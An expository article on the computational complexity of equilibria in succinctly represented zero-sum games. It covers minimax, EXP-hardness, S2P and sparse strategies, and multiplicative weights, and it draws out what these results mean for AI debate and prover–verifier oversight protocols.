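# The Complexity of Equilibria in Succinctly Represented Games, and What It Means for Debate and Prover–Verifier Protocols

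## What is a succinctly represented game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A succinctly represented game, or succinct game, is one in which a short rule or program computes the players' payoffs, while a full table of those payoffs would be exponentially larger. The rules of chess, for example, fit in a leaflet, but a table pairing every possible plan for White with every possible plan for Black would be too large to print. John von Neumann and John Nash proved in the first half of the twentieth century that finite games have equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Whether anyone can compute such an equilibrium is a separate question, which computer scientists have studied since at least the 1990s. This question now matters to AI safety because researchers have proposed supervising powerful AI systems by training them to play games,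 such as debates before a judge, and the case for those proposals rests largely on how the systems would behave at equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games and their value

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The row player picks a row i of a payment matrix M, the column player simultaneously picks a column j, and the row player pays the column player M(i, j). A single row or column is a pure strategy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. If the row player uses the distribution P and the column player uses Q, the expected payment M(P, Q) is the sum of P(i) M(i, j) Q(j) over all rows i and columns j.

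Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, use a two-by-two game called Pennies as their smallest example. Each player shows heads or tails. One player, here the matcher, wins if the coins agree, and the other, here the hider, wins if they differ. Up to a constant, the hider's payments to the matcher are:

| | Matcher shows heads | Matcher shows tails |
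|---|---|---|
| Hider shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Hider shows tails | 0 | 1 |

With pure strategies, the payment depends on who announces a side first. The hider pays 1 if it goes first, because the matcher copies it, and pays nothing if the matcher goes first. Mixing removes this difference, because if either player tosses a fair coin, the hider pays the matcher 1/2 on average whatever the other player does.

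Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game:

min over P of max over Q of M(P, Q) = max over Q of min over P of M(P, Q) = v.

The number v is the value of the game, and strategies that guarantee it are optimal. An optimal strategy need not play each option with equal probability. If a match on heads pays 2 instead of 1, a hider who shows heads with probability p pays 2p on average if the opponent plays heads and 1 − p if the opponent plays tails. These averages are equal at p = 1/3, so the value is 2/3.

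A pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Schoenebeck and Vadhan calculate that in any such equilibrium of the original Pennies, each player shows heads with probability within 2ε of one half.

If a game is given as a table, linear programming can find its value in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The row player looks for probabilities P(i) and the smallest number t such that, for every column j, the average payment P(1)M(1, j) + P(2)M(2, j) + … is at most t. Each column gives one linear constraint, so this is a linear program.

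### From a table to a circuit

Now suppose each player of Pennies shows a string of 100 bits instead of one coin, and the hider still pays 1 if the strings match and 0 otherwise. A Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, can compare the strings bit by bit using about 600 gates. But the table now has 2^100 rows and 2^100 columns, or about 1.6 × 10^60 entries. A computer reading a billion billion entries a second would take about 10^42 seconds to read them all.

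*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, defines a succinct zero-sum game by a circuit C that takes i and j as input and outputs the entry M(i, j) of the payoff matrix. Schoenebeck and Vadhan call the general version a circuit game. It may have any number of players, each with strategies written as bit strings and a circuit that computes that player's payoff. They say the model captures essentially any representation in which the payoffs are efficiently computable. Adding players can also make a payoff table grow exponentially, since a game of n players with two strategies each needs n · 2^n numbers.

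Linear programming still works in principle, but its running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which is exponential in the length of the strategies' names. The method therefore takes time exponential in the size of the circuit given as input. This alone doesn't make a game hard. In the 100-bit matching game, for example, symmetry shows that both players can choose uniformly at random, which gives a value of 2^−100. The difficulty is finding a fast method that works for every circuit, including those with no such visible structure.

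### What counts as solving the game

The minimax theorem guarantees that each of these games has a value and optimal strategies, but it does not provide a fast way to find them. "Solving" a succinct game can mean at least five different tasks.

The most demanding goal is to compute the game's exact value. Fortnow and colleagues report that this is EXP-complete for circuit games, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

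A more modest aim is to approximate the value, and how hard this is depends on the kind and size of error allowed. In the matching game, the answer "zero" is correct to within an additive error of 0.01 and requires no computation, but an answer correct to within a factor of two would have to lie between 2^−101 and 2^−99. Schoenebeck and Vadhan treat approximation with constant, polynomially small and exponentially small errors as separate problems.

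An optimal strategy may be too long to write down, even if it is easy to find. The usual format lists each pure strategy that has positive probability, along with that probability. In the matching game, the only optimal strategy gives equal weight to all 2^100 strings. (Some three-player games with rational payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no list of fractions can express.) Approximately optimal strategies can be much shorter. Fortnow and colleagues use an earlier theorem about games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. In such a game, each player has a strategy within ε of optimal that chooses uniformly from a list of k pure strategies, with repeats allowed, whenever k is at least ln(n)/(2ε²), where n is the larger of the numbers of rows and columns. For 2^100 strategies and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 13,900 strings, which would fit in under 200 kilobytes. The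 standard proof draws the list at random from an optimal strategy and shows that some such list must do well against every opposing choice at once. It therefore doesn't provide a way to find the list without already having an optimal strategy.

A player in a live game only has to draw one move with roughly the right probabilities, not write out the whole strategy. In the matching game, 100 coin tosses are enough to do this, although writing out the distribution over moves is impossible. So a proof that nobody can write down an equilibrium does not by itself show that nobody can play one.

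The remaining task is to check a claimed equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Vadhan point out that testing pure deviations is enough, because if no single row or column does better against the opponent's strategy, no mixture does either. One can test every deviation in turn when the game is given as a table, but a game given as a circuit has exponentially many, and a single profitable one refutes the claim. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent, and that opponent's exploitability is the amount the best response gains over the value of the game.

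Finding a best response can be hard. Suppose the row player submits a social network and the column player submits a list of 300 of its members. The column player wins if all 300 are friends with one another. If someone claims that a particular network is a safe choice for the row player, one winning list is enough to refute the claim, and checking a list means looking up 44,850 pairs of people. But the theorist Lance Fortnow uses the same search as an example in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and writes that nobody knows a significantly faster algorithm than trying all the groups.

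### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources a computer needs to solve them grow with the size of the input. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, as with the 300 friends. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* gives the example of factoring a large number into primes. Multiplying the factors quickly confirms a correct answer, but finding them appears to be hard.

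PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. *Cardinal Grid Slime Trail is PSPACE-Complete* (2026), a paper about a board game, starts from the standard example, which is deciding whether a formula of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …" is true. The formula is structured like a game with alternating moves, where I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have a further move, and so on until someone wins. A computer can explore all the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

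EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and NEXP those solvable in exponential time by a machine that can also guess. NP contains P, and PSPACE contains NP because polynomial memory is enough to try every candidate solution to an NP problem in turn. EXP contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many states, so it must either finish within exponential time or repeat itself forever.

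Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are efficient translations of one problem into another such that an answer to the second yields an answer to the first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case, so many instances of a hard problem can still be easy, as the matching game is.

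Theorists also study algorithms that can use an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. An algorithm with an NP oracle, for instance, can ask whether any list of 300 mutual friends exists and get the answer immediately. The algorithm can't look inside the oracle, whereas anyone who has a circuit can inspect every gate.

The strength of a hardness result depends on which complexity classes have been proved to differ. P and EXP have been proved to differ, so an EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof constructs a program that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for an exponential number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. It therefore disagrees with every polynomial-time program on at least one input.

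Less is known about the classes in between. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must be a real increase in power, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, and P versus PSPACE is also open. A proof that P differs from NP would show that P also differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP, but the converse doesn't hold. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in November 2026. Fortnow judges in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

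Most theorists expect these classes to differ, so a result that assumes they do is still strong evidence of difficulty. It is weaker evidence than an unconditional proof, because the assumption could be false. Many hardness results, for example, had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find a satisfying assignment for a certain type of logical formula. An OpenAI proof refuted it in October 2026. The refutation did not make the problems easy. The conjecture's consequences now need other support, though Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they may still be true.

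### Debate and prover–verifier games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, Irving et al. hope that in every equilibrium both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training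 by self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. They support the proposal with an analogy to PSPACE. The computational hardness of equilibria bears most directly on the hope that self-play can find one.

In a prover–verifier game, a prover, usually the more capable model, offers an answer with an argument for it, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept. The verifier's reward depends on judging correctly. The prover's reward depends on persuading the verifier and, in some versions, also on whether the answer is right. An honest prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct answer, so these games are often not zero-sum.

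Both are succinct games once a trained model does the judging. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts, since human time is expensive. Whoever trains the debaters has access to the judge model's weights, which amount to a very large circuit. If the judge is a person, the trainer has no circuit to inspect and can only put cases to the person and record the answers. Theorists model this kind of access as a human-judgement oracle.

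A game can be far larger than the description of its rules. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a debate has six messages, each 200 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^1,200 possible transcripts, or about 10^5,639. A judge model that can score any of them, with ten billion parameters stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. Nearly all of the transcripts are gibberish, but even with only two sensible choices for each token, there would still be about 10^361.

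The payoff table is even larger than this count, because a pure strategy in a debate is a complete plan rather than a single transcript. The second speaker's plan has to specify a reply to each of about 10^940 possible opening messages.

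## How hard is a one-shot zero-sum game whose payoffs are given by a circuit?

In a one-shot game, each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice, and the circuit then computes the payoff. A debate would have this form if both sides gave the judge one written statement each at the same time (letting them take turns changes the problem). Computing the exact value of such a game is infeasible, whether or not P = NP. Estimating the value to within a few hundredths is much easier, but still hard unless P = NP.

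### Turning a computation into a game

Fortnow and colleagues prove that computing the exact value is hard by translating an arbitrary computation into a game whose value depends on the computation's result. They start from the monotone circuit value problem, which asks whether a given circuit of AND and OR gates outputs 1 on a given input. Evaluating the gates in order answers the question in polynomial time, so the problem is in P. It is also complete for P, because one can convert any polynomial-time computation, step by step, into such a circuit.

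The column player has two columns, w and w′, for each wire w. Probability on w asserts that the wire carries a 1, and probability on w′ asserts that the wire carries a 0. Each row checks these assertions. The row player pays the column player, so the row player looks for a check that makes the payment negative.

Take a single OR gate with output wire o and input wires u and v, which carry 1 and 0 respectively. The game has six columns and ten rows. Six of the rows, one for each ordered pair of wires, have the same form as the first row below.

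| Row | u | u′ | v | v′ | o | o′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance v against u | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Input u is 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input v is 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: o is u OR v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the balance row for u and v, the column player's payoff is its total probability on v and v′ minus its total on u and u′. Every ordered pair of wires has such a row, so the column player loses something unless it gives each wire exactly a third of its probability. Without these rows, it could put everything on one true statement about an input and avoid any statement about the output. The output row penalizes any probability on o′, so the column player has to assert that the output is 1. The two input rows penalize it for misreporting u or v. In the gate row, its payoff is the probability on u plus the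 probability on v, minus the probability on o. This is negative if the column player puts more probability on the statement that the output is 1 than on the statements that u is 1 and v is 1 combined.

With these inputs the value of the game is 0. The column player can guarantee 0 by encoding the true values, with probability 1/3 on each of u, v′ and o. The balance, output and input rows then all have payoff 0, and the gate row has payoff 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0. The column player can't guarantee more, because the row player can play a balance row and its mirror image with probability 1/2 each, and their payoffs cancel.

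Now let both inputs be 0. The row for u then penalizes probability on u instead of u′. A truthful report puts 1/3 on o′, so the output row gives the column player −1/3. The column player does better by spreading small falsehoods across the report. It puts 1/14 on each of u and v, 4/14 on each of u′ and v′, 3/14 on o and 1/14 on o′. No row then gives it less than −1/14. The gate row, for example, gives it 1/14 + 1/14 − 3/14 = −1/14. The row player can guarantee itself 1/14 by playing the output row, the gate row and the two input rows with probability 3/14 each, and the rows that balance o against u and o against v with probability 1/14 each. Every column then gives the column player exactly −1/14, so the value is −1/14.

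Larger circuits work the same way, with two rows for each AND gate, one comparing the gate with each of its inputs. If the circuit outputs 1, a truthful report passes every check and the value is 0. If it outputs 0, every strategy for the column player fails some check, so the value is negative. A strategy that passed every check would put equal probability on every wire, and none on "this wire carries a 1" for any input that carries 0. The gate rows would then rule out probability on "this wire carries a 1" for every gate that outputs 0, one gate after another. That would leave all of the output wire's probability on o′, which the output row penalizes, so the strategy would fail that check.

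### From one gate to exponentially many

A computation that runs for exponentially many steps unrolls into a circuit with exponentially many gates, too many to write down. But the large circuit's layout is very regular, because a computer applies the same few rules at every step and at every place in memory. A small circuit can therefore take a gate's number and compute the gate's type and inputs. This is enough to compute any single entry of the payoff table, so the enormous game has a short description. Anyone who could compute the game's exact value could read off the result of the original computation, so computing the value is EXP-hard. The problem is also in EXP, since one can write out the whole table and run linear programming on it.

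Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) proved the EXP result earlier, using a different construction, in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, which studies games that two powerful players play before a polynomial-time referee. One player names a fact of the form "at step t, memory cell l holds symbol a". The other names a rule of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The first player earns 1 if its fact is the rule's conclusion and loses 1 if it is one of the premises. The payoff also includes a small correction of (j − 1)/|R|, where j is the number of premises and |R| is the number of facts true in the actual run.

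If the computation accepts, the first player can name a true fact at random. Against a rule with three true premises and a true conclusion, the player gains 1/|R| and loses 3/|R| on average, and the correction of 2/|R| brings the total to zero. If the computation doesn't accept, the second player can keep the first player's average payoff below zero.

*DVALUE for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2018) adapts this proof to a simpler kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum Boolean game, each player sets some of the variables in a logical formula, and the first player wins if the formula is true. A formula is more limited than a circuit because it has to repeat any intermediate result that it uses twice. The payoffs are also limited to winning or losing, so Ianovski replaces each fractional payoff with a side game that the first player wins with the right probability. For a payoff of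 a/b, the side game uses b numbers arranged in a circle. The first player picks a run of a neighbouring numbers, the second player names one number, and the first player wins if the run contains it. Both do best to choose at random, so the first player wins with probability a/b. Finding the value of these games is still EXP-complete, so the problem is just as hard when the judge only picks a winner.

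This hardness is unconditional, because P and EXP are known to differ. But the theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm that estimates values to within 0.01. In the game for a circuit with m wires and output 0, the column player can report every wire truthfully, and then it loses only against the output row, by 1/m. The value therefore lies between −1/m and 0. With 2^100 wires, the games for output 0 and output 1 differ in value by less than 10^−30, so the algorithm could return 0 for all of these games and always be within its allowed error. The construction with facts and rules has the same weakness, because |R| is exponentially large and the payoffs depend on corrections of size 1/|R|.

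*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) distinguishes two models. In the exact model, the answer is yes if the game's value is at least 1/2 and no otherwise. In the approximate model, the answer is yes if the value is at least 2/3 and no if it is at most 1/3. The EXP-completeness of one-shot circuit games is a result about the exact model. The approximate model is the relevant one for people who train debaters, because they could not measure a difference of 10^−30 in a win rate and would have no reason to care about one.

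### Short lists that play almost as well

Approximation is easier because there are always nearly optimal strategies that can be written as short lists. Newman, Althöfer, and Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, each proved a version of this result, called the sparse-strategy theorem. The proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose all payments lie between 0 and 1. Draw k rows independently from an optimal strategy for the row player, allowing repeats, and consider a single column j. The average payment in column j over the k rows is an average of k independent numbers, each with an expected value of at most v, the value of the game. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, puts the chance that this one exceeds v + ε at no more than e^(−2kε²). If the opponent has n columns, the chance that any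 column at all exceeds v + ε is at most n times as large:

n · e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 as soon as k > ln(n)/(2ε²).

If the chance of drawing a bad list is below 1, at least one good list exists. That list keeps the payment at or below v + ε against every column, and therefore against every mixture of columns.

If the opponent has 2^1000 strategies and ε = 0.1, then ln(n) is about 693 and k is about 34,660. If the player also has 2^1000 strategies, each entry is a 1,000-bit string, and the list takes up a little over four megabytes. A slightly longer list of 40,000 random draws has a chance below 10^−46 of being bad.

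The list's length is proportional to the logarithm of the number of strategies the opponent has, so doubling the length of the opponent's strings doubles the list. Precision has a larger effect, since halving ε makes the list four times as long. At the precision used in the EXP-hardness proof, the bound on the list's length is exponential, so the theorem no longer guarantees a short list.

### Rival lists before a verifier

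The complexity class S2P contains the problems that two rival provers can settle by each submitting one short proof at the same time. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes both provers as all-powerful, with one arguing for yes and the other for no before a polynomial-time verifier. If the correct answer is yes, the first prover has a proof that makes the verifier accept, no matter what the second submits. If the correct answer is no, the second prover has a proof that makes the verifier reject, no matter what the first submits.

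Suppose, for example, that the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a social network has an even number of members. Each prover submits a list of names. The verifier throws out any list whose members aren't all friends with one another, and answers yes if the longest remaining list has an even number of names. The truthful prover submits a largest group, and no rival can produce a longer valid list. The verifier never has to search for a largest group, which may be very hard to find, because it relies on the provers to find one if it matters to them.

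Fortnow and colleagues prove that estimating the value of a circuit game is complete for the promise version of S2P, where "promise" means that the problem covers only games whose value lies clearly on one side of a threshold. Estimating the value is at least as hard as anything in the class because every S2P contest is already a succinct game. The rows are the no-prover's possible proofs, the columns are the yes-prover's, and the payoff is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the value is enough to decide the answer, because the value is 1 when the answer is yes (some column contains only 1s) and 0 when it is no (some row contains only 0s).

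Conversely, the sparse-strategy theorem shows that the problem belongs to the class. Suppose each player has 2^1000 strategies and the value is either at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The yes-prover submits a list of about 34,660 columns, and the no-prover submits a list of as many rows. The verifier evaluates the circuit on all 1.2 billion pairs, out of 2^2000 in the full table, and accepts if the average payment is above 0.5. If the value is at least 0.7, some list of columns earns an average of at least 0.6 against every row, and so against any list of rows the no-prover submits. If the value is at most 0.3, some list of rows likewise keeps the average payment to at most 0.4 against any list of columns.

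The same scheme can handle a verifier that tosses coins. In another of the paper's constructions, the row player chooses a string w, and the column player chooses a proof and a string z. The verifier uses the bitwise exclusive-or of w and z, a string with a 1 wherever the two differ, as its coin tosses. Because neither player sees the other's string before choosing, the result is random if either player chooses its string at random, whatever the other does, so neither can bias the coins.

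S2P contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, including all of NP. The best upper bound that *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* reports is Cai's result that S2P is contained in ZPP with an NP oracle. ZPP algorithms are randomised and always finish in polynomial time. They never give a wrong answer, but with small probability they report failure. Estimating the value is therefore at least as hard as NP, but a randomised algorithm could do it quickly if it had a fast way to solve NP problems.

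### Finding the strategies by repeated play

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analyse a method that finds good strategies by simulating many rounds of the game. The row player begins with equal weight on every row. In each round, the column player chooses the column j that earns the most against the current weights. The row player then multiplies the weight of each row i by β^M(i, j), where M(i, j) is the row player's loss when row i meets column j, and β is a fixed number slightly below 1. The larger a row's loss, the more its weight shrinks, and a row with zero loss keeps its weight.

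For example, the method can be applied to the version of Pennies in which a match on heads pays twice as much as a match on tails, with the payments scaled to 1 and 1/2 and β set to 0.9. The matcher chooses heads for the first seven rounds, and the hider's probability of showing heads falls from 0.5 to 0.32. After that, the matcher chooses tails about twice as often as heads, and the hider's probability stays close to 1/3, which is optimal for the hider. The share of rounds in which the matcher has chosen heads also settles at 1/3, which is optimal for the matcher.

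The general proof compares the row player's average payment with what the best fixed strategy would have paid, in hindsight, against the same sequence of columns. Over T rounds with n rows and a suitable β, Freund and Schapire show that the difference is at most

√(2 ln(n)/T) + ln(n)/T.

The column player gets at least v per round on average, since it always plays a best response. The row player's best fixed strategy in hindsight would lose at most v per round on average, since it responds to a known mixture of columns. The difference between these two averages is small, and both the row player's average strategy and the uniform mixture of the column player's choices are within that difference of optimal.

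For 2^1000 rows and ε = 0.1, this bound gives about 152,000 rounds. The column player's record is then a list of that many strings, a little over four times as long as the list guaranteed by the sparse-strategy theorem. Fortnow and colleagues use a looser bound from a later paper by Freund and Schapire, 3√(ln(n)/T), which gives about 624,000 rounds. Either number is modest for a computer, but in each round the row player would have to update 2^1000 weights and the column player would have to search 2^1000 columns.

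Fortnow and colleagues get around the first obstacle by never writing down the weights. A row's weight depends only on the columns chosen so far, so those columns and the payoff circuit determine every weight. The algorithm then needs a way to draw each row with probability proportional to its weight. If every row holds lottery tickets in proportion to its weight, a ticket drawn uniformly from all of them belongs to each row with exactly that probability. Checking whether a ticket is valid is easy, since it only means adding up the row's payoffs against the columns chosen so far. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank had shown how to use an NP oracle to draw uniformly from any set whose members are easy to recognise, so the algorithm can use their method to draw a ticket.

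The column player's search also needs the oracle. The algorithm samples enough rows, say 40,000, that every column's average payoff against the sample is close to its true average. It then asks the oracle whether any column has a total payoff of at least w against the sampled rows. If all payoffs are 0 or 1, binary search over w finds the highest total in about 16 questions. Another 1,000 questions find a column that reaches this total, one bit of its name at a time. Because the sample is imperfect, the column may fall slightly short of a best response, but this adds little to the final error.

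Fortnow and colleagues set the allowance for each step at one-twelfth of the target error, to absorb all the sources of error. With their bound, this raises the number of rounds in the example to about 90 million, though the number still grows only polynomially. At the end, the algorithm asks the oracle whether any row or column does noticeably better than the estimate allows, and it reports failure if one does, so it never gives a wrong answer. Fortnow and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily remove the coin tosses. A deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with such an oracle have no polynomial-size circuits, and they regard such a lower bound as a major advance.

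### What would follow if P equalled NP

If P = NP, a polynomial-time procedure could replace the oracle, and a randomised polynomial-time algorithm could find approximately optimal strategies for a circuit game. Conversely, S2P contains NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for estimating the value would prove that P = NP. Approximation is therefore feasible in the worst case if and only if P = NP, while computing the exact value is infeasible either way.

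The formal question doesn't settle what people can do in practice. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while SAT solvers, programs that search for satisfying assignments of logical formulas, work well on the instances people care about. A SAT solver could stand in for the oracle in a small game. But a single question about the best column involves one copy of the payoff circuit for each sampled row. If the circuit is a judge model, the formula contains 40,000 copies of a large neural network, and good performance on ordinary industrial problems is little reason to expect a solver to handle a formula that large.

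The recent progress on satisfiability doesn't help either. The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis solves 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, in less than exponential time. According to Fortnow's account on Computational Complexity, the exponent in its running time is of order n log log n/√(log n) for n variables. In theory, this reduces the time needed to answer an oracle question for sufficiently large inputs. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input.

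### When a relative error is required

The results so far allow an additive error, such as 0.1 in either direction. Limiting the error to 10 per cent of the value is stricter when the value is tiny, as in the 100-bit matching game. Fortnow and colleagues prove that approximating the value within a constant factor is hard for Π2P, the class of questions of the form "for every y, is there a z such that …?", where the final condition is easy to check.

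One such question is whether a given circuit C is as small as possible, meaning that every smaller circuit A disagrees with C on some input x. In the corresponding game, the row player chooses A, the column player chooses x, and the column player receives a payoff of 1 if the two circuits disagree on x and 0 otherwise. If some smaller circuit always agrees with C, the row player chooses it and the value is 0. Otherwise, the column player can pick an input at random. If inputs are 1,000 bits long, C and any smaller circuit A disagree on that input with probability at least 2^−1000, so the value is above zero. An additive estimate can't distinguish 2^−1000 from zero, but an estimate within a factor of two does, because the only number within a factor of two of zero is zero.

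Relative approximation is therefore strictly harder than additive approximation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes, each defined by putting more "for every" and "there is" conditions in front of an easy check, and most theorists expect each level to be larger than the one below. A parallel algorithm by Luby and Nisan, scaled up to succinct games, puts relative approximation in PSPACE, but Fortnow and colleagues leave open whether it lies anywhere in the polynomial hierarchy. P = NP would make additive approximation feasible, but they could not show the same for relative approximation.

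An additive guarantee will usually be enough for judging debates, because a debater who wins 50 per cent of the time and one who wins 51 per cent are nearly the same to a trainer. The exception is when a very rare outcome would be catastrophic. The difference between probabilities of 0 and 2^−20 could then matter a great deal, and an additive error of 0.01 would hide it.

### Circuits against inputs

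The game between a circuit and an input goes back to Andrew Yao, who used games between algorithms and inputs to study randomised computation. In this game, a good strategy can be short and still hard to find.

Suppose the row player chooses a circuit of size i, the column player chooses an input, and the row player loses 1 if the circuit disagrees with C on that input. If C has an equivalent circuit of size s, then for i = s the row player can always play that circuit and never lose. Fortnow and colleagues run their algorithm on i = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the estimated value is at most about 1/4. The algorithm then returns a short list of circuits, most of which are right on any given input, so their majority vote is right on every input. For n-bit inputs the combined circuit has size of order ns + n log n, so it may be somewhat larger than the smallest one. An additive estimate of the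 value is therefore enough to find a fairly small equivalent circuit, but not to certify the smallest.

They set up a similar game for satisfiability. The row player chooses a circuit that tries to find satisfying assignments, and the column player chooses a formula and an assignment. The row player loses if the assignment satisfies the formula but the circuit fails to find a satisfying assignment. If some small circuit succeeds on every satisfiable formula, the algorithm finds a list of circuits such that, for each satisfiable formula, at least three-quarters of them succeed. However, the algorithm needs an NP oracle to find this list, and such an oracle can already solve satisfiability.

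The player who chooses inputs also has short strategies. Lipton and Young show that if every circuit for a problem must be large, there is a fixed list of inputs on which all much smaller circuits do badly. In one version, the list has 9s inputs and every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of them wrong, provided that n is large enough and the smallest fully correct circuit is at least 27n times larger than s. They call the list an anti-checker and find its existence surprising, since getting most of a fixed list right seems much easier than getting all 2^n inputs right. Here too, the proof shows only that the list exists.

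Even in a game with two rows, a short optimal strategy can be hard to find. Let C be a circuit that outputs 0 on the all-zeros input, and restrict the row player to two circuits, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. As before, the row player loses 1 if its circuit disagrees with C on the input that the column player chooses. If C never outputs 1, "always 0" is a perfect strategy and the value is 0. If C outputs 1 on any of its 2^1000 inputs, the column player can choose between that input and the all-zeros input with equal probability. The row player's best strategy is then to choose between its two circuits with equal probability, and the value is 1/2. Both candidate strategies are short, and an estimate of the value to within 0.2 would show which is right, but choosing between them requires deciding whether C ever outputs 1, which is NP-complete.

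## What changes when players take turns, hide information or forget?

Players in a one-shot game learn nothing before they choose, so they have nothing to react to, conceal or forget. Feigenbaum and colleagues study what happens when players exchange messages first. In their framework, a yes-player claims that an input x has a certain property, and a no-player denies it. Both have unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time referee passes messages between them for a polynomial number of moves and then declares a winner. The referee may toss coins and may hide each player's questions and answers from the other.

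The questions such a game can settle depend on what the players know when they move. Chess players have perfect information because they see every earlier move. A poker player who remembers every card and bet they saw has perfect recall, but not perfect information, because they can't see the other hand. A bridge partnership has imperfect recall if we treat the two partners as a single player, because that player "forgets" East's cards when bidding for West.

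The table combines the results in Feigenbaum's survey, including those Feige and Kilian proved in 1997. Its two columns cover the exact model and the approximate model, which has a gap between 1/3 and 2/3.

| What the players see and remember | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Hidden information, both remember, one round | EXP | PSPACE |
| Hidden information, both remember, many rounds | EXP | EXP |
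| Only the yes-player forgets | NEXP | NEXP |
| Only the no-player forgets | coNEXP | coNEXP |
| Both forget | At least EXP with an NP oracle | At least EXP with an NP oracle |

The class coNEXP is NEXP with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Both contain EXP, but nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from EXP or that EXP differs from NEXP.

### Alternating moves and polynomial memory

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that perfect-information games of polynomial length decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes one such game, in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge then reads them and picks the winner.

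Two players can treat a quantified formula as a game of this kind. Take the statement "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x OR y) AND (y OR z) AND (NOT y OR NOT z)", where each variable is 0 or 1. The yes-player sets x, the no-player sees x and sets y, and the yes-player sees both and sets z. The yes-player wins if all three conditions hold. The last two require z to differ from y, which the yes-player can always arrange because it moves last. The yes-player must set x to 1, because otherwise the no-player could set y to 0 and make (x OR y) fail. The formula is true because the yes-player has a winning strategy, which is to set x to 1 and then set z to the opposite of y.

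A computer can discover this by depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before backing up to try another. It starts with x = 0 and y = 0, finds that neither value of z wins, and rejects x = 0 because the no-player has a winning reply. It then tries x = 1 and finds that z = 1 wins against y = 0 and z = 0 wins against y = 1. The search checks five of the eight final positions, and at any moment it only has to remember the current values and which alternatives it has already tried. With 100 variables there are 2^100 final positions, but the search needs only a few hundred bits of memory beyond what it takes to evaluate the formula.

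This search shows that polynomial memory is enough to compute the winner of such a game. The converse requires turning any computation that uses polynomial memory into a game. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show how, using a game about paths. Suppose a computer with 100 bits of memory runs for 2^100 steps, and the yes-player claims that it ends in an accepting state. The yes-player names the computer's state halfway through the run. The no-player picks the half it doubts, and the yes-player names the state halfway through that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the referee checks it.

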